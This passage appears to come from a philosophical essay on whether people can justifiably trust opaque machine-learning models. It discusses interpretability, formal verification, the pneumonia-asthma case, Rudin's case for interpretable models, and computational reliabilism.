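For a 60-year-old with a body mass index of 25 who eats 8 grams of salt a day, the estimate is 80 + 30 + 20 + 16 = 146. Each coefficient can be read as a claim about the world. The 0.5 for age means that, among people with the same body mass index and salt intake, those who are ten years older have blood pressure about 5 points higher on average. A cardiologist could compare that with other studies, and she would be suspicious if the coefficient for salt were negative. Coefficients do not establish causes, and they can mislead when the inputs rise and fall together, but she can still identify the specific claim she disagrees with.

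A small neural network could check whether the two electrodes of a heart monitor are properly attached. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 if the corresponding electrode registers a heartbeat and 0 if it does not. If only one registers the beat, the other has probably come loose, so the output y should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear regression cannot do this, because a signal from electrode 1 should raise the output when electrode 2 has no signal and lower it when electrode 2 has one, and a single coefficient cannot do both.

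The network manages it by first computing two intermediate numbers, h₁ and h₂, called hidden units. The expression max(0, z) means z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise. One set of weights that works, which we can call the sum network, is:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Another set, the difference network, also works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

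| x₁ | x₂ | Sum network: h₁, h₂ | Sum network: y | Difference network: h₁, h₂ | Difference network: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A weight has meaning only in combination with the other weights in its network. Both networks are right in all four cases, yet the weight from electrode 2 to h₁ is +1 in the sum network and −1 in the difference network, so a cardiologist can't read either number as a claim about electrode 2 and dispute it. The size of a weight is no more informative by itself. We could multiply everything inside one of the brackets by ten, divide that unit's weight in the last line by ten, and get the same output for every input.

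These networks have so few weights that we can work out what each whole network does. The sum network counts the signals and makes a correction when there are two, while the difference network compares them. This soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take about 33,000 years, and understanding the model would also require working out how they interact.

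Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) rate the interpretability of different methods from 1 to 5 in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*. Linear regression gets 5, decision trees (which reach an answer through a series of simple questions) get 4, and neural networks get 1. These scores are judgements, not measurements. The reviewers also caution that a complex model need not have learned anything complicated. Training can lead a large network to fairly simple representations of its data, which researchers can sometimes recover with special tools.

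It may still be hard to describe what a network has learned in familiar terms. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses later work in which Humphreys called deep networks representationally opaque. Their representations are spread over many units, and working out what they refer to takes further inference. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who helps choose a model's features might pick the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, and her colleagues can discuss whether that choice is sensible. If the network constructs its own features from the pixels, they may be unable to tell what it is measuring. Humphreys worried that such systems would push scientists out of the centre of their own inquiry. Ratti considers this too pessimistic, because scientists keep meaningful control over other important parts of the system.

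### Proving that a network has a property

Engineers can sometimes prove something about a network without understanding it. In formal verification, they state a property precisely and prove that it holds for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. Mathematicians have long had general guarantees for the simplest networks. Creel's example is the perceptron of 1958, which adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. She notes that such results rarely apply to the deep networks now in use. Verifiers therefore usually check one property of one trained network at a time.

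The two electrode networks are small enough to verify by hand. Suppose that the electrodes now report the strength of the signal, as any number from 0 to 1. There should be no alarm when they nearly agree, so we might want this property:

If x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.1, then y is at most 0.1.

The difference network has this property. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, so y is at most 0.1. If x₂ is larger, the same reasoning applies with the electrodes swapped. The sum network does not have the property, although the four tests in the table did not reveal this. When both signals are 0.5, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1 and the alarm goes off even though the electrodes agree.

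The proof covered infinitely many inputs with only two cases because each hidden unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is a linear formula. But a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of about that size, which were prototypes for a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. One of the properties concerned what the networks should advise when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier, Reluplex, avoided trying most of the combinations. Katz and his colleagues also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete for networks built from max(0, z) units, which are very common. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to check once someone has found it, as with the two signals of 0.5, but nobody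 knows a method that can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real networks are easier to verify. Verifiers have also improved a great deal. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, calculates limits on what each unit can output and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. It can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but it often proves only modest things about them, such as that no change below some very small size will alter the label the network gives a particular image. Kimi K2 has about 100,000 times as many parameters as a network with ten million.

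Under standard cryptographic assumptions, moreover, someone can tamper with a model in ways that no feasible inspection would detect.

Even a much faster verifier could not prove that the heart model gives the right diagnosis. A verifier can only check a property written in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. The input here is a list of voltages, so someone would have to specify the correct diagnosis for every possible list. Engineers train a model because they cannot write such a rule. They can compare the model's answers with the labels that cardiologists gave to particular traces, but this tests the model only on those traces and does not prove that it is right about others.

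An engineer might instead prove that a little electrical noise would never change the model's answer for one trace. That would reassure the patient if the answer was right. If it was wrong, the proof would mean that the model was also wrong about every nearly identical trace with the same correct diagnosis.

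## The view that a model must be understood before it is believed

One possible conclusion is that the patient should not believe the heart model at all. Nobody can prove that its diagnoses are right, and nobody can follow how it arrived at a score of 0.9 for her trace. The philosophical argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. A belief is justified only if the believer, or someone she can consult, is able to assess the reasons for it.
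2. Nobody can assess the reasons behind an opaque model's answer.

It follows that she is not justified in believing a diagnosis just because an opaque model produced it. Under the first premise, she may believe her doctor without working everything out for herself, because another cardiologist could look at the same trace and judge his reasons. Hardwig's chains of trust likewise ended with someone who had the evidence, but if the heart model makes the diagnosis, the chain ends with a calculation that no cardiologist can judge.

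An engineer might answer that she can check how often the model has been right. Defenders of the argument reply that past successes support a new diagnosis only if the new trace resembles the old ones in the respects that matter, and that we cannot tell which respects matter without knowing which features the model uses. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites the philosopher David Watson, who asks how anyone could be confident in a model's predictions without knowing the reasons for them.

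Grote makes a more limited claim about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it might stop a model from working on new patients or stop clinicians from using it to make good decisions. A case from the 1990s shows how a model can do well on test patients and still be dangerous to new ones.

### The pneumonia case

Hospitals wanted to admit the pneumonia patients who were most likely to die and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die, using data from 9,847 patients to build each model and 4,352 others to test it. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate models were neural networks, but the project's researchers decided not to use them on patients.

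They changed their minds because of another model, which learned explicit rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics straight away, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

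The rule was therefore true of patients who received the usual care, but the project meant to use the predictions to decide who would receive it. A model that had learned the rule could have recommended sending asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher. Testing would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive treatment, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored well.

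Caruana and his colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in the network's workings. They could have dealt with asthma by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they worried that it might have learned other such patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

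They chose logistic regression instead, which is like linear regression but outputs a probability. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one coefficient. However, it was less accurate than the neural network. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. On one pneumonia dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, while on another the gap was about 0.02.

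Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the dataset with the smaller gap and tried a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has this form:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each f is a curve that training fits to one feature, and each g covers a pair of features. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can see on a graph exactly what each one contributes. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changed the score, an 86-year-old with such a fever would have log odds of at least about −0.85, a risk of at least 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

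The asthma term again lowered the risk, and this time anyone could see it. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the rule-based model had missed. The researchers suspected the same cause, and an expert could remove any of these terms or redraw its graph. They also compared accuracy on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

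| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models built in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison does not include the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the additive model. On these data, readability did not reduce accuracy. But the figures are a poor guide to which model to use on patients. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC, since the mistake improves predictions on the test patients' records.

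Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is a mistake only for some purposes. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under ordinary care should keep it. People can decide whether the pattern suits the intended use only if they know it is there.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Drawing on this kind of experience, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build interpretable models from the start for decisions such as parole or medical treatment. She thinks the definition of "interpretable" depends on the field, but it usually means limiting a model's form so that its users can follow it or so that it respects what experts already know. An interpretable heart model might measure each beat and then apply rules about whether it came early and whether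 it was unusually wide, and a cardiologist could dispute those rules.

Many developers instead build an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original in every case, we could use it and discard the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user does not know which ones.

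An explanation can also predict a model's answers while getting the model's reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model could have relied on race even if COMPAS used only those two factors. Rudin argues that the simple model therefore could not show whether COMPAS itself depended on race.

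COMPAS also illustrates her claim that opacity often buys no accuracy. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of this complete model:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
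- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimizing a simple quantity:

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A short list also leaves clerks fewer entries to get wrong. If they make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

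This comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it looks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret. The comparison shows that a court doesn't need to buy a secret formula, but it doesn't show that four lines of rules can match a neural network.

Rudin has better evidence for that from other projects. In a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, the organizers asked for a black box and an explanation, but an interpretable model did just as well. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data, and correcting them.

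She suggests why models that are both accurate and readable might exist in many fields. When data are limited, a large number of models often fit them about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. She makes clear that this is a conjecture. It is most plausible for problems like predicting rearrest, where the data come as a table of meaningful features and no method does much better than the rest.

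It is less plausible that interpretable models can match opaque ones on images, sound and text. Rudin, however, cites an image network that identifies a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples from training, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. Evidence from physics is mixed. Doboszewski and Elder cite a prediction in a 2018 review that neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider would trade interpretability for performance, but also a 2022 study in which interpretable models produced catalogues of star clusters about as good as existing ones. In their 2025 review, Wetzel and colleagues still describe simpler models as limited to relatively simple relations. Nobody has shown that an interpretable model can match the leading language models, so a rule against opaque models would currently mean doing without the leading language models.

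Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She admits that interpretable models can take much more work to build and that too broad a ban might drive companies away. But she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and she thinks many developers do not look for an alternative because they can charge for a secret model and do not suffer the consequences of its errors. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the more innocent explanation that the field developed through work on low-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error matters little.

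### Whether understanding is what people need

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as safety or freedom from discrimination. If they can get those things another way, they do not need an interpretation.

Wetzel and colleagues answer the complaint about vagueness by separating several meanings of interpretation. One kind of interpretation describes the operations inside a network, and another describes how its outputs depend on its inputs. The pneumonia researchers needed only the second kind. They could have switched asthma on and off in each patient's record and watched how the network's prediction changed. With only 46 features, they could have done this for every one.

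Krishnan's argument therefore works well for dangers that people can name in advance, like discrimination by race, but less well for those nobody has thought of. The 46 features form 1,035 pairs, and a pair may matter even when neither feature does much alone. The heart model is harder still to check, because its inputs are voltages, and a cardiologist would learn little from changing one of them.

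Tim Räz, another philosopher, questions whether simple models are as easy to understand as they are reputed to be. He examined linear models, decision trees and additive models, and found that they are interpretable for different reasons. The additive models in the hospital study partly support his caution. The pneumonia model's risk score jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they say the second jump may also be an accident of the data. Their readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so they discuss only the six most important for each of three patients. Even the asthma rule, which anyone can read, made sense only after doctors explained how hospitals treat asthmatics.

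This does not refute the argument from accessible reasons, which requires only that the patient can consult someone able to assess the model. But it makes that requirement harder to meet, because a doctor can learn what the model does by reading a term but still needs other evidence to judge whether it should do that.

Emily Sullivan takes that other evidence to be the main issue. She argues that scientists are prevented from using a model to understand the world by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. The pneumonia case fits her argument. Every model in it, readable or not, had learned from deaths under ordinary care, but the researchers wanted to know who would die if sent home. Reading the rule did not give the doctors the missing evidence about untreated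 asthmatics, but it let them notice that the evidence was missing, which the neural network's accuracy had not.

### Black holes

Opaque models carry less risk for astronomers than for hospitals, and offer them more benefit. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many images would fit them, so algorithms have to fill the gaps. The work is slow, and the image the collaboration published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed it up, and Doboszewski and Elder ask whether astronomers should insist on models they can understand.

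They see little reason to, provided that astronomers can establish a model's reliability under these conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Scientists keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
- They test the model in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- If they use it beyond that domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

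The first three conditions would be enough for monitoring black holes that the telescope has already imaged at a similar resolution. Sharper images or new kinds of observation would also require the fourth.

Doboszewski and Elder use a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope pictures as their main example. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and an opaque network trained on their work then proposed 2,487 more. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of those. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity did not undermine its reliability as a classifier. But scientists did not confirm about a third of its proposals, so a reader of the final catalogue relies on the scientists' checks at least as much as on the network.

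A method called PRIMO is harder to trust, although its workings are less opaque. It produced a sharper image of the black hole M87* by learning from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on details finer than the telescope could resolve, because no independent method can check them. When astronomers decide whether to trust a method, being able to check its results matters more than being able to follow how it works.

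They do find opacity harmful when something has gone wrong and nobody can tell why. None of the standard simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, reproduces all eleven observed properties that scientists tested. The fault might lie in the physics, the measurements or the computation. In another example, a network trained on one set of simulated galaxies could estimate the universe's matter density from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Its opacity made the cause of the failure hard to find.

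Doboszewski and Elder do not extend their conclusion to courts. An astronomer wants an accurate image, but a defendant may also have a right to know why he received a particular score and whether his race affected it. They accept that this is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model in court.

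## The view that shown reliability is enough

Astronomers have little need to follow an opaque method's calculations when they can check its results by other means. Some philosophers similarly think that if the heart model reliably gives the right diagnosis, the patient is justified in believing it, even if no cardiologist could assess how it arrived at a score of 0.9. They reject the premise that a belief is justified only if someone can assess the reasons for it.

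### Reliable processes

Their starting point is process reliabilism, which holds that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. Kappel's account of trust rests on the same view, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. He counts a process as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, as looking at something in good light does and guessing does not. A reliable process may sometimes fail, and a single success doesn't make a process reliable, because a bad process can succeed by luck. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but we can infer little about the next cup from a lucky one made by a bad machine.

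Humphreys applied the idea to computers. In a 2004 book he wrote that scientists "must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" in computational work, but he did not say in detail what should replace it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) reports Humphreys's later answer, which is that an instrument gives us a basis for knowing a fact if its output represents that fact accurately and comes from a process that produces a high proportion of accurate outputs.

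Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a fuller theory, which they call computational reliabilism. They wrote mainly about simulations but expected much of the theory to apply to other uses of computers. Their principle is:

If a person believes a claim because of the results of a reliable computer simulation, then that belief is justified.

A simulation can be reliable without anyone knowing it. Goldman's theory requires only that it be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also want to explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their methods. They therefore allow a scientist to believe a result without examining the computation, but require her to give reasons if she claims that the computation is reliable.

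Suppose a researcher simulates how neighbourhoods become segregated, starting from households placed at random. If the program's choice of places follows a hidden pattern, she cannot trust the result, however good the rest of the simulation is. She needs evidence that this program is reliable, and then evidence that her test of it is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends. Goldman's novices faced a similar regress, and he stopped it with predictions they could check for themselves, such as that of an eclipse. Computational reliabilism seems to need something similar, because tests that only support one another would never be checked against the world.

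### Four grounds for calling a computation reliable

Nobody can survey all the steps, so most of the evidence has to come from outside the computation. Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence, and we can try each on the heart model.

They consider verification and validation the strongest. Engineers verify a program by checking that it correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, and validate it by checking how well its results match the world for the intended use. To verify the heart model, they might confirm that the hospital's computer reads the voltages in the right units and gives each trace the same score as the developer's computer. To validate it, they might run it on 2,000 traces not used in training and compare its answers with cardiologists' diagnoses. If the two agree on 1,900, or 95%, the engineers still have to decide whether that is good enough, and whether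 the traces resemble those of the hospital's patients.

The high ranking suits simulations better than trained models. People who write a weather simulation start from equations and can verify that the program solves them, but the makers of the heart model have no equation for the right diagnosis. They can verify that the software runs the trained network correctly, but a network that has learned the wrong thing would also pass. Validation therefore has to provide most of the evidence that the model is reliable.

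In robustness analysis, scientists build several different models of the same thing. A result that all the models produce is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, and the scientists look for the shared structure that produces it. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. Both put the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time, but the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in the second. The timing is therefore a robust result, more so than the size of the epidemic.

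The heart model's makers could train networks of other designs on traces from other hospitals and check whether they all find extra beats in the patient's trace. Goldman's warning about disciples applies, because networks that learned from the same cardiologists' labels may repeat the same mistakes. Opacity is also a problem, because the makers can't learn why the networks agree if nobody can tell what structure they share.

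Past successes and failures are evidence about techniques as well as individual models. Engineers tend to keep methods that work and drop those that don't. If the heart model's type of network has done well on other medical signals, that counts somewhat in its favour, though a method that works in one field may fail in another. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to protect patients from a software fault. A hospital would want to know that the makers of the heart model had avoided those mistakes.

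Experts supply the assumptions behind a model and a sense of which results are plausible. A cardiologist would be suspicious if the heart model found dangerous rhythms in half of a group of healthy teenagers. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak ground for trust on its own, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic. But they note that climate scientists have to rely on it more, because there is too little data to validate some simulations properly. Expert knowledge is also the ground that helps the patient least, because she would first have to work out which experts to believe.

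### Why accuracy is not sufficient

In his 2026 chapter, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and reorganizes the evidence into three types of reliability indicator:

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example for the heart model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well people specify, code, test and maintain the system | It is accurate on new traces and copes with gaps in the data |
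| Scientific practice | Whether the system makes sound use of the field's concepts, theories and expertise | Its diagnostic categories are the ones cardiologists use |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned | Other hospitals repeat the tests and argue about the results |

He also defines reliability as a tendency to give good results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A good record is evidence of that tendency but is not the same thing. The heart model might have a perfect record on people lying still and fail on people who are walking.

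On this account, accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network achieved an AUC of 0.954, close to a perfect score. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that they were justified in believing its classifications. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the researchers had not connected their categories to any theory of crime.

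He is right about the verdicts, but a strict reliabilist would give a different reason. On this view, the missing theory would not matter if the network could identify criminals anywhere, but the test couldn't show that it could. "Criminal" meant someone convicted by a court or wanted by the police, and the network could have used any difference between the two sets of photographs. People who know the subject are more likely to notice such problems in a test, so their knowledge is useful evidence about reliability, but it need not be a separate condition for justified belief.

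Durán himself allows that researchers can come to believe a result from a system without much theory. BenevolentAI, which draws on models of genes, diseases and drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that found the drug by data analysis alone. Researchers should not have taken that version's result at face value, but they could have come to believe it after considering it alongside what they knew about the disease and running clinical trials.

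He also warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reporters found that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its answers matched the local doctors' judgement. The local doctors may have been mistaken, but a hospital there would still have had little reason to rely on Watson's answers.

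As Durán acknowledges, the revised theory does not specify how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. If the heart model scored well on new traces but cardiologists disliked its categories, two careful reviewers could apply the theory and reach opposite conclusions.

### Drugs, doctors and double standards

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. If medicine accepts such drugs, it seems inconsistent to reject a model because nobody understands how it works. London (2019) makes this kind of parity argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He discusses an older standard for expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, which required the system or its user to justify a recommendation by showing how it followed from the causes and principles at work in the field.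 Doctors could not have met that standard for aspirin before 1971.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque. They suspect that people hold algorithms to an "unrealistically high standard" because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. In psychological research reported by Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this leniency to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

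The comparison with drugs gives this view limited support, because drugs and models are usually tested differently. Doctors trust a drug because of what happened to people who took it. In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so researchers can compare those patients with similar people who did not. A typical test of a model only compares its answers with existing records. The pneumonia network did well on that kind of test, although using it could have sent home asthmatics who were at high risk of dying. A trial in which it decided who was admitted could have revealed the danger, at some risk to the asthmatics. If models should meet the same standard as drugs, hospitals should adopt an opaque model only after a trial of how patients fare when doctors use it.

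The comparison with doctors is harder to assess. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs it in two premises before rejecting it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful. People could treat doctors and models alike by asking both for better reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, arguing that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One relevant difference is scale, since a model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. A patient can also ask her doctor what would change his mind, and he may give a useful answer even if he cannot say exactly what made him think of the diagnosis.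 On the other hand, a hospital can test a model on 10,000 traces in an afternoon, far more than it could ask a doctor to read.

Doctors also tend to overestimate their own judgement. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, points to strong evidence that actuarial methods, which calculate predictions from statistics, often outperform clinicians, yet clinicians undervalue them. But many of these methods are simple formulas that anyone can read, so their success is a stronger reason to distrust clinical intuition than to accept opaque models.

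Some authors call it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an interpretable medical model to a more accurate opaque one. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against this charge. The charge does not apply where an interpretable model is just as accurate, as the additive models were in the hospital study. The parity argument is strongest where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate and a trial has shown that patients do better with the opaque one.

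### Rare but serious errors

Suppose two versions of the heart model are each wrong once in 1,000 traces. When Model A is wrong, it confuses two kinds of harmless extra beat, which doesn't change the treatment. When Model B is wrong, it classifies a deadly rhythm as harmless, so the patient goes home and dies. Both are right 99.9% of the time, so they are equally reliable under a theory that counts only how often a model is right.

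Humphreys raises this objection to reliabilism, including his own earlier version of it. He calls mistakes like B's statistically insignificant but serious errors, and argues that even one can require us to stop regarding a system as reliable. Serious enough errors undermine the belief that a source "truly knows what they are talking about".

Durán illustrates the problem with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for a format with a maximum of 32,767. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. This one failure hardly changed the software's overall success rate, but it showed that the software was not reliable for Ariane 5.

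An error can be serious because it does great harm or because it is absurd, and not every serious error is both. Good cardiologists might also make the mistake that leads a model to misread an ambiguous trace, even if that mistake is fatal. If the model found a healthy heartbeat in the flat line from an unplugged monitor, the error might harm nobody, but it would cast doubt on the model's other answers. Humphreys's remark about knowing what one is talking about fits absurd errors best, whereas models A and B differ in the harm their errors do.

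Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error occurs, engineers should run the system again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, such as a passing hardware fault, and they can go on regarding the system as reliable. If it does recur, it is almost certainly systematic, and the remedy depends on what was wrong with the evidence for reliability:

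- The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. A face-matching system that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks, so its users should suspend their trust until the conditions return or engineers adapt the system.
- The evidence may be of the wrong kind, like facial measurements as a sign of criminality. Users may rely on it only until better evidence becomes available that would undermine their belief.
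- Some evidence may be missing. NarxCare, a system that flags possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán gives more weight to scrutiny by doctors and other experts, who can check critical cases and override the earlier assessment.

The rerun test is less useful for trained models than it sounds. With fixed parameters, the heart model will normally give the same trace the same score every time, so nearly all its errors will count as systematic. Many language models choose their words partly at random, which creates the opposite problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in twenty, a rerun after a bad answer will look fine 95% of the time, even though the danger is a stable feature of the model. The test also can't be applied to Ariane 5, because the rocket destroyed itself. Durán concedes this and treats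 the failure as a case of the wrong kind of evidence instead.

Durán's other remedies are sensible advice for after an error, but they do not answer the objection. His theory leaves severity out of its definition of reliability, so before anyone has died it gives no reason to prefer model A to model B. Durán is more convincing when he says that Humphreys asks for too much. Baricitinib can be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, but this did not make BenevolentAI unreliable for everyone else. If one serious error always disqualified a source, few experienced doctors would qualify either. A better response is to measure each kind of error separately and set a stricter limit on the dangerous ones.

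### Reliable for whom, and at what risk

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) adds practical stakes to computational reliabilism, drawing on a debate about whether such stakes affect what a person knows. In one example, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they might say you don't know until you have checked the opening hours. Some philosophers hold instead that you know just as much in both cases, but need more certainty before you act when the stakes are high. The patient should be equally careful on either view.

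Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnecessary follow-up test does one unit of harm and that sending home someone with a deadly rhythm does 2,000. If nothing else matters, a doctor should skip the test only when the probability of a deadly rhythm is below about 1 in 2,000. Model B, which is right 99.9% of the time, does not meet that limit. Model A could be wrong far more often and still be good enough. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes also call for more thorough reasons for thinking a system meets its limit. They also say that false alarms, missed dangers and errors affecting particular social groups may each need their own limits.

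They also argue that reliability depends on both the computer system and the person who interprets its output, because the two together produce a belief and people interpret the same output differently. Their example is KIARA, a project to develop robots that can explore places too dangerous for people, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that a door is certainly there, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but its makers designed the map for solid sources. A police officer who doesn't know this may think that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Similarly, the heart model might be reliable when a cardiologist interprets it but unreliable when the patient does, if she takes a score of 0.9 to mean that nine out of ten such patients have the condition.

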